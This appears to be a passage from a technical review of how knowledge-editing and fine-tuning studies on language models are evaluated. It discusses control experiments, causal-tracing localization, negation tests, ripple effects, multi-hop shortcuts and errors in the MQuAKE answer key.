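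Researchers can use plain fine-tuning as a control by changing the training data. If they fine-tune one copy of the model on the claim and another on shuffled answers, using the same settings, the two runs differ only in the content of the training data.

### Does editing change how a model weighs evidence?

Anand (2026) ran most of these controls in the preprint *Sequential knowledge editing*, and some failed in instructive ways. The study tested whether a thousand edits affect how a model treats documents about unedited facts. This matters because many deployed systems retrieve documents and put them in the prompt. When a document contradicts what the model learned in training, the output can follow only one of them.

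Anand edited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with 1,000 CounterFact claims, using MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two versions of LoRA, one with aggressive training settings and one with gentle settings. The test facts shared no subject with the edits. Anand kept the 174 of 500 candidates that the unedited model answered correctly and confidently under three prompt templates. Each question came with one of four kinds of passage: one that agreed with the model's remembered answer, or one that gave a different answer as a genuine update, as a plain false claim, or as a claim with an unsupported appeal to authority.

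For each question and passage, Anand computed a margin:

*A* = log *P*(answer in the passage) − log *P*(the other answer).

A positive margin means that the model follows the passage, a negative one means that it does not, and a larger margin in either direction means greater confidence. The average margin was misleading. In a pilot with 1,000 LoRA edits, it fell by 2.70 while the median fell by 6.06, because large movements in opposite directions partly cancelled. The standard deviation of the margins fell from 12.08 to 5.56, so the model distinguished less sharply between facts. Anand reports this as a spread ratio, here 5.56/12.08 = 0.46.

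A narrower spread isn't necessarily harmful, so the main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. Imagine a system that may decline to answer. It answers its most confident question first, then the next most confident, and so on. Coverage is the share of questions it has answered so far, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The AURC is the average risk as coverage rises to 100%. With four questions and one error, it can vary a great deal:

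| Where the one error falls | Risk after 1 answer | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the least confident answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| On the most confident answer | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Both models are right 75% of the time, but only the first can avoid its error by declining to answer when its confidence is low. The AURC also rises if a model makes more errors, so it measures both accuracy and how well confidence orders the answers.

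Anand ran five controls: a no-edit rerun, random noise matched to the size of the edit in each layer, the same kind of noise at five strengths, shuffled answers, and an unedited model with its confidence rescaled to match the edited model's. The last control addresses the possibility that editing only makes a model less confident about everything. Dividing every margin by the same number narrows their spread but doesn't change their order, so it cannot raise the AURC.

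The table gives the results for 1,000 edits. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 0.25. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The spread ratios are for the plain false passages.

| Condition | Rise in AURC | Spread ratio | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.6275 | 9.80 |
| Matched noise | 0.005 | 0.978 | 0.6250 | 9.90 |
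| Gentle LoRA | 0.107 | 0.640 | 0.6275 | 28.96 |
| MEMIT | 0.102 | 0.622 | 0.6050 | 11.49 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 0.124 | 0.460 | 0.6100 | 39.23 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.164 | 0.534 | 0.2750 | 30.70 |

The no-edit rerun reproduced the baseline, which clears the pipeline. Gentle LoRA raised the AURC about twenty times as much as noise of equal size, although its MMLU score did not change at all. (All the MMLU scores are multiples of 0.0025, which suggests a test of 400 questions. If so, the model got 251 right both times, though not necessarily the same 251.)

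In a separate test with real retrieval, the retriever returned a correct, an outdated and an adversarial document for every question. The unedited model answered 59.2% of questions correctly, compared with 47.1% after gentle LoRA and 45.4% after MEMIT. This makes the AURC result less likely to be an artifact of comparing two fixed answers.

### Raising the noise until the model breaks

The matched noise did almost no damage of any kind, so comparing the edited model with it does not rule out that editing harms the whole model more than noise of equal size does, and that poor judgement about documents is just one symptom.

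To test whether general damage explained the effect, Anand increased the noise in five steps. At the strongest setting, MMLU fell to 0.3725 and AURC rose by 0.088. MEMIT raised AURC by 0.102, with MMLU at 0.6050. If general damage were the explanation, AURC should have risen more in the noised model, which had the lower MMLU score.

The argument depends on how one measures damage. Gentle LoRA looks harmless by MMLU, but its perplexity of 28.96 is worse than the strongest noise's 25.97. At roughly equal perplexity, the comparison is between 0.107 and 0.088, and most of the difference between gentle LoRA and noise disappears. Anand treats gentle LoRA as the cleanest case because its MMLU score held up, but MEMIT seems to be a better one. Anand compared MEMIT with noise that did slightly more damage on both measures (MMLU 0.5650, perplexity 12.44) but hardly narrowed the spread, and MEMIT's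 spread ratio was lower by 0.366, with a 95% interval of 0.276 to 0.452.

### The control that exposed an artefact

Shuffled answers can show whether the content of the edits matters, which noise cannot. After 100 edits with aggressive LoRA, training on the real answers and training on the wrong pairings created by shuffling produced nearly the same narrowing, with spread ratios of 0.45 and 0.49. Anand therefore describes the effect of aggressive LoRA as an artefact of fine-tuning and does not base the main claim on it. The harm is still real for anyone who uses those settings, but the control rules out the insertion of those particular facts as the cause.

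At 1,000 edits, the shuffled answers were no longer a useful control because they broke the model. MMLU fell to 0.3875 with aggressive LoRA and 0.2825 with MEMIT. Comparing a working model with a broken one doesn't isolate the effect of the edits' content.

The matched noise failed in a similar way on a second model, Mistral-7B. Aggressive LoRA changed that model so much that noise of equal size destroyed the control model too. Researchers should check that a control model still works before they subtract its score.

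Anand's list of 57 tested versions of Qwen also lacks a shuffled run for gentle LoRA. Since shuffled answers accounted for the whole effect of aggressive LoRA at 100 edits, they might account for the effect of gentle LoRA as well. The model still worked well after MEMIT with 100 shuffled answers, scoring 0.6175 on MMLU, but the paper gives no spread ratio for that run. The evidence supports the claim that running an editor a thousand times affects a model's use of documents more than random disturbance does, but whether the content of the edits plays any part is still open.

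### Broken models with perfect edit success

Anand tested five pairings of a model with an editing method, and three ended near chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits. The score fell to 0.2750 for Qwen with AlphaEdit, 0.2425 for Mistral with MEMIT, and 0.2125 for Mistral with aggressive LoRA. Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout, and specificity looked unremarkable. This is possible because the usual CounterFact score only compares two answers, and a broken model may still rank the new answer above the original.

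Whether AlphaEdit appears to break Qwen in a single run can depend on the order of the edits and the batch size. When Anand applied the same 1,000 edits in three different orders, MMLU ended at 0.2750, 0.2450 and 0.5175. The MMLU score was 0.2275 with batches of 50 and 0.5750 with batches of 200.

Some collapses show up in standard scores. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that ROME's retention and specificity both fell to zero by the 25th sequential edit on both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. MEMIT kept both scores at 1.0 in the same test on GPT-J. Whether a collapse shows up in standard scores seems to depend on the method and the model, so a study also needs at least one test of general capability.

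AlphaEdit also produced the largest rise in AURC in the results above. Anand rightly doesn't count this rise, because when a model is guessing, a higher AURC doesn't show that it has lost the ability to assess documents in particular.

### Training on unrelated text

The LessWrong post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* applies the unrelated-text control to synthetic document finetuning. Its author trained two Llama-3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, on documents for three of the false claims from Wang and colleagues. The claims were about baking a cake, a new dwarf planet, and sums whose results depend on where they are calculated, and each had between 40,000 and 80,000 documents.

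The post measures belief from the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a statement, instead of from its answers. A simple classifier called a probe reads them. To build it, the author averaged the activations for true statements and subtracted the average for false ones. The result is a direction *w*, and for a new statement with activations *a*,

estimated probability that the model treats it as true = σ(*w* · *a*),

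where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The author fitted the probe to statements about the meanings of Spanish words, then tested it on cities and on comparisons of numbers. On the 8-billion-parameter model, its average accuracy was 93.5%.

After training, the author applied the probe to 40 plain statements, some true (the Great Wall of China is in China) and some false (Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*). Each control model had trained on 80,000 examples of travel-booking dialogues (chosen as neutral text), conversations with a helpful assistant (truthful text) or maths problems (a change of subject matter). The results are for the 8-billion-parameter model.

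| Training text | Average for true statements | Average for false statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False baking instructions | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| False dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| False arithmetic | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Travel-booking dialogues | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Assistant conversations | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Maths problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

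If the author had tested only the unedited model and the three models trained on false claims, the smaller gap might have been caused by training of any kind. Training on the dialogues and conversations didn't change the gap, which is evidence against that explanation. The author concludes that false facts in particular blur the model's distinction between true and false statements.

The maths problems make this conclusion doubtful. They reduced the gap more than the false baking instructions did, to 0.75, and nothing suggests that they taught falsehoods. The author mentions the change of subject matter as a possible cause. That could apply to the false documents too. Besides being false, they differ from travel bookings because they are articles and reports that return to one odd topic thousands of times. Documents from the same pipeline about the correct way to bake a cake would be a closer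 control.

The post also tests the edited model on control beliefs. For each false claim, the author used a language model to generate 20 unrelated statements, such as that sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins, and checked them by hand. Control beliefs show how far a change spreads within one model, whereas a control dataset helps to show what caused the change.

In the 3-billion-parameter model, training on the false baking instructions raised the probability of the claim itself by 0.53 and of related statements by 0.27. But the probabilities of unrelated statements also shifted, so some of the 0.27 may be a general drift in the probe's readings. In the larger model, the probability of the claim rose by 0.38, but that of related statements hardly changed (−0.02), and that of unrelated statements stayed mostly the same. The author trained only the larger model on the control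 datasets, so the results don't show whether training on travel bookings would have shifted the smaller model's unrelated beliefs just as much.

The unrelated control beliefs also help check the post's finding that beliefs with very high or very low starting probabilities shifted the most. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern even if training had no effect, but the pattern should then appear in the controls too. The author found no systematic trend in them, so regression is probably not the whole explanation.

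### The same edit in another place

Some studies go beyond showing that an edit worked and claim that it worked because it changed the weights that stored the fact. The control for this claim is to make the same edit elsewhere in the network. If that works equally well, the original edit's success is not evidence of where the fact was stored.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, ran this control on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they first used causal tracing, the noise-and-restore method with which Meng and colleagues chose where ROME should edit. The tracing effect of a group of layers is the share of the right answer's lost probability that comes back when the researcher restores them:

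tracing effect = (*p*(restored) − *p*(noised)) / (*p*(clean) − *p*(noised)).

In one example, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" for the Space Needle from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.5. Layers with a high effect are supposed to be the ones that carry the fact.

They then used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at nine different layers, one layer at a time. They scored each edit with the normalised gain from earlier, here the fraction of the possible rise in the false answer's probability that the edit achieved. If it matters where a fact is stored, edits should work best at layers with a high tracing effect.

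Larger tracing effects did not predict higher edit scores. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The average edit score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. If we treat these averages as success rates, an edit is at most about 1.03 times (0.99/0.96) as likely to succeed at layer 6 as at those other layers, so a successful edit is almost no evidence that the fact was stored at layer 6.

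A regression led to the same conclusion. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages may exaggerate the contrast. Nearly every edit succeeded except at the last layer, so much of the 94.7% may reflect failures at that layer, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. The results for reworded prompts are more informative. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation in those results, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. Tracing was somewhat more useful than the main result suggests, but still not very.

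Another objection is that the model may spread each fact over so many layers that every edit hits part of it. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and the result hardly changed. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and editing under the same noise that causal tracing uses. Across these tasks and four editing methods, the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in edit scores.

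### How an edit can work where the fact is not

Each layer of the network adds to an internal state that later layers take as input. A strong enough addition at one layer can override what the others contributed. Hase and colleagues suggest that this is why edits succeed at almost any layer.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a more specific mechanism. Each layer that ROME edits computes a long list of activations, then multiplies it by a matrix to produce its output. The matrix maps some patterns of activation to zero, so they don't affect the output. One such pattern might distinguish the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum. Another pattern could push the output towards "Rome" but is normally dormant because it stays the same for both landmarks. An edit can connect the two, so that the pattern for the Eiffel Tower triggers the push towards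 "Rome". The model then gives the new answer even though it used neither pattern to recall the old one.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 XL by building changes to the activations that closely imitated ROME's edits at layers 20 to 35. When they removed the part that the matrix ignores, the edit scores fell below 0.001, so the imitated edits depended almost entirely on a pattern that normally has no effect. They don't consider ROME a failure for this reason, since an editor is allowed to build a new pathway, but they think it is a mistake to infer from its success that the edited layer stored the fact.

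### Why the control edit must be a good one

An edit at another location may fail because the location is wrong or because the edit is poor. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that a researcher could easily confuse these two causes.

Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between positions in a text. Earlier work had used probes to find 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness, and had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to their outputs. Wang and Veitch compared these heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and multiplied a score for truthfulness by one for informativeness. The chosen heads did much better (*p* = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). At this point, the comparison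 seemed to support the claim that truthfulness is localized in those heads.

They then replaced the fixed vector with the best edit they could find for each set of heads, by training the model to prefer truthful answers while allowing changes only at those heads. Edits at random heads often worked as well as edits at the chosen ones, and both came close to training with no restriction on the heads. The earlier difference probably arose because the same activations were used both to choose the heads and to compute the vector, which favored the chosen heads.

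Edits to sixteen heads might succeed because they have a lot of freedom, so Wang and Veitch also trained edits at single heads. They chose 24 heads at random, and editing any one of 5 of them worked as well as training the whole model. None of the 5 had stood out in the probe results. Even an edit to one head out of 1,024 can therefore succeed when that head isn't where the model represents truthfulness.

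Truthfulness is a general tendency, and single facts may behave differently. The chosen heads also kept a slight advantage when the test compared the probabilities of fixed answers. But researchers using this control for facts should also search for the best edit separately at each location.

### What defenders of localization can reply

One reply is that causal tracing locates facts poorly. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. If tracing is this unstable, its failure to predict edit success is little evidence about whether facts have locations. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they located facts by setting internal states to zero. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up work on other models again found that the choice of layer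 predicted edit success better than tracing did.

The result may also depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In one, LLaDA, the tracing effect and edit success rose and fell together across layers, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33 because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had declined.

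Hase and colleagues allow for a different defence of causal tracing. The method may correctly show where information about a fact passes through the network, even if the best place to change the answer is elsewhere. On this view, their results show that edit success cannot confirm the tracing, but not that the tracing is wrong.

The strongest reply is that edit success is the wrong outcome to compare. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) confirms the doubts about causal tracing, but argues that a better method of locating facts makes edits more robust. The researchers looked for the layers that add the relevant fact to the model's internal representation of a subject. For athletes, these were the layers where a probe's accuracy at identifying the person's sport rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only those layers in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to assign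 some athletes a different sport. Their controls included edits to the whole model, to layers found by causal tracing, and to random parts with the same number of weights.

On multiple-choice questions, a format not used in the editing, edits to the fact-lookup layers produced the new answer more often than any other edits, by a margin of more than 40%. Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at layers found by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the old answers, compared with about 20% for models edited at the fact-lookup layers. Edits at other locations had apparently left much of the old knowledge in place and changed only how the model expressed it.

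*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which edits a model that also handles images, reports a smaller difference of the same kind. Edit success was almost equal for the layers chosen by causal tracing (95.22) and the last three layers (94.77), but scores on a finer test of generalization were 75.01 and 70.90, respectively.

The advantage that Guo and colleagues found did not hold when they changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player to golf. Edits at most locations then worked about equally well. Their experiment is still the better design for testing a claim about mechanism, because it includes evidence from the unedited model about where the fact enters, edits of equal size at other locations, and tests that those other edits can fail.

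## Has the model learned the fact or only a link to the answer words?

Training on shuffled answers can show whether an edit made "English" more likely for Danielle Darrieux in particular or for everybody, but not what the model now connects with her. The model may treat English as the language she grew up speaking, or her name may only make the word "English" more likely in any text that follows.

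A locate-then-edit method could easily produce only a link to the answer words, because it acts at the last token of the subject's name. A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal state at "Darrieux" is the same whether the sentence continues with "is" or "is not". The edit therefore pushes the model towards "English" before it has processed the rest of the sentence. Later processing may still cancel this push where it doesn't belong, but the edit does nothing to ensure that.

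Liu and colleagues compare editing with adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which adding a little meaningless noise to a photograph of a panda makes the classifier label it "gibbon". Attackers and editors both look for a small change that produces a chosen output, and this goal does not favour changes that teach the model the fact over changes that only produce the answer words.

After an edit changes Darrieux's language from French to English, reworded questions can't show whether the model has learned the fact or only a link to the word "English", because "English" is the right answer to all of them. If a model with the belief and a model with only the link would each give that answer 95% of the time, a score of 95% is no evidence for either. Neighbour questions, such as what language Léon Blum spoke, don't help much, since a link confined to Darrieux's name wouldn't change the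 model's answer of "French".

### Negated edits and negated questions

Liu and colleagues added the word "not" to the questions to test whether a model had learned the fact or only a link to the answer words. They also negated the edits. For example, they edited each model to say either that Darrieux's mother tongue is English or that it is not English, then had it complete a sentence ending in "is" or "is not". They ran nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each run made 2,000 edits from one of four datasets, in batches of 100.

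The table shows how often Llama produced the exact answer word from the edit ("English" in this example). Each cell gives the lowest and highest percentage among the nine methods.

| Edit | Question | CounterFact | ZsRE | MQuAKE | Wiki-CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is English" | "is" | 95.6–98.4 | 93.6–96.4 | 77.9–96.7 | 65.1–78.3 |
| "is English" | "is not" | 66.9–76.7 | 83.0–88.6 | 52.4–64.9 | 4.2–8.2 |
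| "is not English" | "is not" | 96.0–97.8 | 93.6–95.7 | 77.2–95.9 | 59.4–73.8 |
| "is not English" | "is" | 75.6–86.4 | 81.9–91.9 | 67.3–81.8 | 34.2–55.8 |

If the models had learned what the sentences mean, the scores in the second and fourth rows should be low. Liu and colleagues subtract these scores from those for matching edits and questions. For MEMIT on CounterFact, the difference is 28.8 points (98.2 − 69.4). The results for Qwen are similar.

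The fourth row should worry anyone who uses these methods. Before the edit, the model presumably encoded Darrieux as a French speaker, so "is not English" was consistent with what it had already learned. Editing in that sentence still made the model answer "English" most of the time.

Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. That is too strong for Wiki-CounterFact, where the edited models gave the inserted answer after "is not" in at most 8.2% of cases. (The paper says the unwanted scores are usually higher on this dataset than on the others, but its own figures show the opposite.) But the scoring rule makes a big difference. MEMIT scores 6.2% by exact match and 80.3% if the inserted answer only has to be more probable than the old one. After "is not", the model usually wrote something else, but it still ranked the inserted answer above the old one.

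### How the unedited model handles "not"

Liu and colleagues do not report how the unedited models completed the negated sentences, so we can't tell whether editing caused the failure.

If "not" has little effect on unedited Llama's output, the model might complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French" 70% of the time. A perfect edit from French to English should then make it complete the same sentence with "English" 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues found about this rate on CounterFact. In this case, the high score would show that the model handles negation poorly, but it would not be evidence about the edit.

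So the study needs two baselines from the unedited model. The first is how often it gives the inserted answer after "is not". This could be fairly often, since "Her mother tongue is not English" is a true and natural sentence about a French speaker. The second, more important baseline is how often it gives its original answer after "is not", which shows how it handles negation of a fact it had already learned. A researcher can also have the edited model complete "The mother tongue of Léon Blum is not". If it outputs "French" there too, the problem isn't specific to edited facts.

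Some evidence suggests that a model can handle negation poorly even before it is edited. Hase and colleagues' 2024 study, which proposes a Bayesian standard, tested negation before and after editing. In a consistent model, the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Their model's error on a measure of this was 0.22 before the edits and 0.23 after. That model was tiny and trained on artificial sentences, so Llama may well handle negation better. The low scores on Wiki-CounterFact are consistent with a weakness that predates editing, though they could also come from how that dataset words its questions.

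The negation results show that models can score above 95% on standard edit success and still give the inserted answer when it should be wrong. High edit success is therefore compatible with an edit that created only a link to the answer words, though the results don't establish that the edits did only that.

### True or false

Liu and colleagues also asked the edited models whether statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. Here the question contains the inserted answer, and the correct reply is "True". The table compares MEMIT's ordinary edit success with its accuracy on this test, in percent.

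| Dataset | Llama, edit success | Llama, "True" | Qwen, edit success | Qwen, "True" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 64.6 | 93.4 | 37.3 |
| ZsRE | 95.4 | 64.4 | 96.5 | 48.8 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 60.9 | 58.0 | 13.6 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 32.8 | 69.9 | 14.9 |

Liu and colleagues treat the drop as further evidence of shortcuts, but the Llama results can also support the view that the model learned the fact. The study left out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, so every success in the table is a statement that the model had previously called false. On CounterFact, the edit changed the model's answer from "False" to "True" in 64.6% of the remaining cases. A link to the word "English" alone would not obviously lead the model to answer "True".

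The exclusion rule also lowers the scores a little. Suppose the unedited model labels 20 of 100 statements "True" and 80 "False". After the edit, 15 of the 20 are still "True", and 40 of the 80 have become "True". The rule drops the 15 but keeps the 5 that changed to "False", so accuracy is 40/85, or 47%. Dropping all 20 would give 40/80, or 50%.

A larger problem is that an edited model may become more likely to answer "True" to any statement. After edits with EMMET, Qwen answered "True" to 74.1% of the MQuAKE statements, although edit success was only 38.2%. With the other eight methods, it answered "True" to between 11.9% and 16.8%. To detect such a bias, researchers can add statements that should be false after the edit, such as that Darrieux's mother tongue is French, or Dutch, or not English. The last of these would also help to detect a model that might accept a statement because "Darrieux"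 and "English" are a familiar pair. As with negation, it would be useful to know how often the unedited model answers "True" to statements of facts that it completes correctly.

### Six kinds of implied fact

A model that has learned a claim should also give answers consistent with at least some of what follows from it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark based on this idea. It contains 2,000 recent changes to Wikidata, 1,000 false edits to randomly chosen facts and 1,000 false edits about popular subjects. A program uses hand-written rules to generate roughly 19 to 27 questions per edit.

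The examples in the table assume an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The last two columns show the percent accuracy of LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the edits about popular subjects. The prompt starts with "Imagine that", followed by the claim and then the question.

| Kind of question | Example | ROME | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization: a rule such as symmetry applies | Who are Carminowe's siblings? | 22.0 | 57.2 |
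| Compositionality I: the edit combines with a fact about the new answer | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | 37.4 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II: the question reaches the edited fact through another subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 16.2 | 67.6 |
| Subject aliasing: the subject has another name | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | 100 | 100 |
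| Preservation: other right answers remain | Is Tyka Nelson still his sister? | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity: facts that don't depend on the edit remain | Who is Prince's mother? | 20.6 | 78.0 |

Averaged over all six kinds of question, ROME scores 49.4 and the prompt 81.3. But that average includes questions whose answers an edit should not change, and questions about aliases, where the correct answer is the inserted one. On the first three kinds alone, ROME averages about 25 and the prompt 70.

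The answer to both kinds of question about who Prince's siblings are is Carminowe. ROME succeeds every time when the question uses another version of Prince's name, but fails five times out of six when the question refers to him only as the founder of a record company. A link triggered by his name would produce this pattern.

The prompt is a positive control. LLaMA derived most of these consequences when the prompt stated the claim, so a general inability to combine facts can't explain ROME's low scores. The comparison isn't exact. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked and questions that the unedited model had answered correctly, so the two methods may have been scored on different cases. The word "Imagine" may also lead the model to treat the claim as hypothetical rather than true.

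If an edit only linked the subject to the new answer words, the model would keep its old answers to questions that depend on the edited fact. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures on such questions after ROME edits to LLaMA, and the model had kept its old answer in only 20.5% of them. It gave no definite answer in 45% and a wrong or irrelevant one in 34.5%. So ROME did more than link two names, but its other effects mostly disrupted related answers instead of updating them. These models are several years old, and accuracy with ROME rose with model size, so a current model might score higher.

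### Shortcuts through multi-hop questions

Multi-hop questions combine an edited fact with another fact. *MQuAKE* (2023), the benchmark that made them popular, reports that GPT-J answered 43.4% of its multi-hop questions correctly before editing and 7.6% after edits with ROME. These figures aren't directly comparable because the edits change which answers count as correct, and they don't show how often the unedited model already gave the new answers. *FAME* (2024), another benchmark, reports the unedited model's accuracy for comparison. MEMIT raised accuracy on two-hop questions only from 14.5% to 17.6%, and lowered it on five-hop questions from 7.9% to 6.0%.

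A wrong answer to a multi-hop question doesn't prove that the model missed the edited fact. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which continent will host the next Olympic Games. If the host country is Japan, the model can get "Asia" from Japan, or it may link "Olympic Games" directly to "Asia" because the two appeared together so often in its training data. After an edit that moves the Games to France, a model that uses this shortcut still answers "Asia", even if it names France when asked for the host country.

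Ju and colleagues found that the first subject and the final answer appeared together in Wikipedia text for more than two thirds of 3,000 MQuAKE questions. For a question about the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, "Twitter" and "United States of America" appeared together 35,435 times. This makes a shortcut possible but doesn't show that a model uses one. To look for shortcuts in GPT-J itself, they compared the units that mattered for a multi-hop question with those that mattered for its separate steps. For pairs that often appear together, the overlap was 2.89% with ordinary examples in the prompt and 3.46% when the prompt asked for written reasoning. The difference is in the expected direction, but both numbers are so small that they are hard to interpret. Ju and colleagues attribute about 20% of multi-hop failures after editing to shortcuts.

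A learned fact might also fail to carry over because of where the edit was made. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* reports that models look up a subject in deeper layers when the question only implies it. Editors usually change shallow layers. If a question refers to Darrieux only as the star of one of her films, the model may not identify her until after the edited layers, and the edit then fails. The same claim inserted at other layers might work.

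Shortcuts can produce false successes too. If an edit replaces a French chief executive with an American one, a model asked for the chief executive's citizenship may answer "the United States" because that is the most common answer for chief executives. *PokeMQA* (2023) guards against this by requiring the model to write out each step and counting an answer as correct only if every step is correct. A test that doesn't ask for written steps can check them with separate questions, as *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) does by scoring the edited fact, the unedited fact and the two-hop question. If the model gets both single facts right but the two-hop question wrong, it has trouble combining them. Asking the same three kinds of question about unedited facts would show how often the model has this trouble without an edit.

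### Wrong answers in the answer key

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQuAKE-Remastered*, found that many of the expected answers in the MQuAKE data were wrong. Most of the errors arise when several edits are applied to the same model. One case inserts the claim that the Indian actor Kamal Haasan is a citizen of the USA. Another case also depends on his citizenship, but its expected answer assumes that his citizenship never changed. A model that had learned the first edit perfectly would be marked wrong on the second case.

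When all 3,000 cases of the most widely used subset are edited at once, such conflicts invalidate the answers to 998 of them. *DeepEdit* (2024) had reported the same number. When Zhong and colleagues edited only 100 cases but tested all 3,000, the edits invalidated the answers to 2,013, or 67%. In a second set, based on real changes over time, the figure was 1,421 of 1,868, or 76%.

The two larger percentages don't apply to most published results, because studies usually tested only the cases they had edited. With 100 edits, just 14 of those cases conflict. Editing a fresh copy of the model for each case avoids the problem.

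Even then, all three versions of the question leave out a step in 672 of the 3,000 cases. One case should ask for the religion associated with Albert Mohler's employer, but every version asks for Mohler's own religion. An edit that changes his employer should change the expected answer, so a model that answers the question as written will be marked wrong. The dataset also contains four duplicated cases and three cases with contradictory edits about whether Nintendo or Fiat makes the Ford Mustang.

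MQuAKE's scoring rule raises scores because a model passes a case if it answers any one of three versions of the question correctly. A model with an independent 20% chance on each version would pass 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of cases. A model's answers to the three versions are not independent, so the actual inflation is smaller, but the unedited model still needs the same three attempts before its score is subtracted from the edited model's.

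### Questions from mined rules

*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) aims to generate tests of an edit's consequences without hand-written rules. A program called AMIE3 searches a database for regularities (for example, spouses usually share a citizenship), and a language model turns them into questions. If an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, the test may include a question about her husband's nationality.

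The study edited three sizes of GPT-2 and scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the answer key. With constrained fine-tuning, GPT-2 Large scored 24.58 on the edited facts and 0.45 on the related ones, the largest gap in the study. With ROME, GPT-2 Medium's score fell from 16.36 to 8.67.

These numbers don't show much about consequences. A score of 16 on the edited facts suggests that most of the edits failed, and there is no score for the unedited model for comparison. The expected answer to one sample question, about Carl Sagan's occupation, is "author", which doesn't seem to depend on any edit. Knowledge Neurons, an editor that changes individual units in the network, scored only 1.34 on the edited facts but 14.26 on the related ones. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues see this as a sign that the method generalizes well, but it seems more likely that the model already knew many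 of the related answers, since a failed edit can hardly have consequences.

The example of Hobson's husband is also flawed because a correction to her record doesn't prove that his is wrong, even though spouses often share a citizenship.

### What ought to follow from an edit?

Hase and colleagues argue that this difficulty affects nearly all tests of consequences. An edit might teach a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, but it doesn't settle whether both are American, both are Canadian, or both are from somewhere else. Any edit that only denies something has the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he could live in many other places. For stranger claims, such as that the moon is made of cheese, nobody can list the consequences.

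Even an ordinary claim often changes only how likely other claims are. If biologists report that a new species is a vertebrate, that should affect how likely we think it is to be venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. The right answer also depends on what the model believed beforehand, since people with different background beliefs can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. If a model is told that the Space Needle is in London, with no source or evidence, it might be sensible for it to keep some doubt.

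An answer key that accepts only one particular consequence of an edit may therefore mark a reasonable answer wrong. Evaluators can fairly expect the edited model to reject the statement that Darrieux's first language was French, but they can't fairly expect it to say that she was born in England.

A practical way to write the answer key is to have the unedited model answer each question on the assumption that the claim is true, and to keep only the questions it answers consistently. The edited model's answers are then compared with these. The unedited model's answers may be wrong, but using them removes some arbitrary choices by the researcher.

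### An ideal reasoner for comparison

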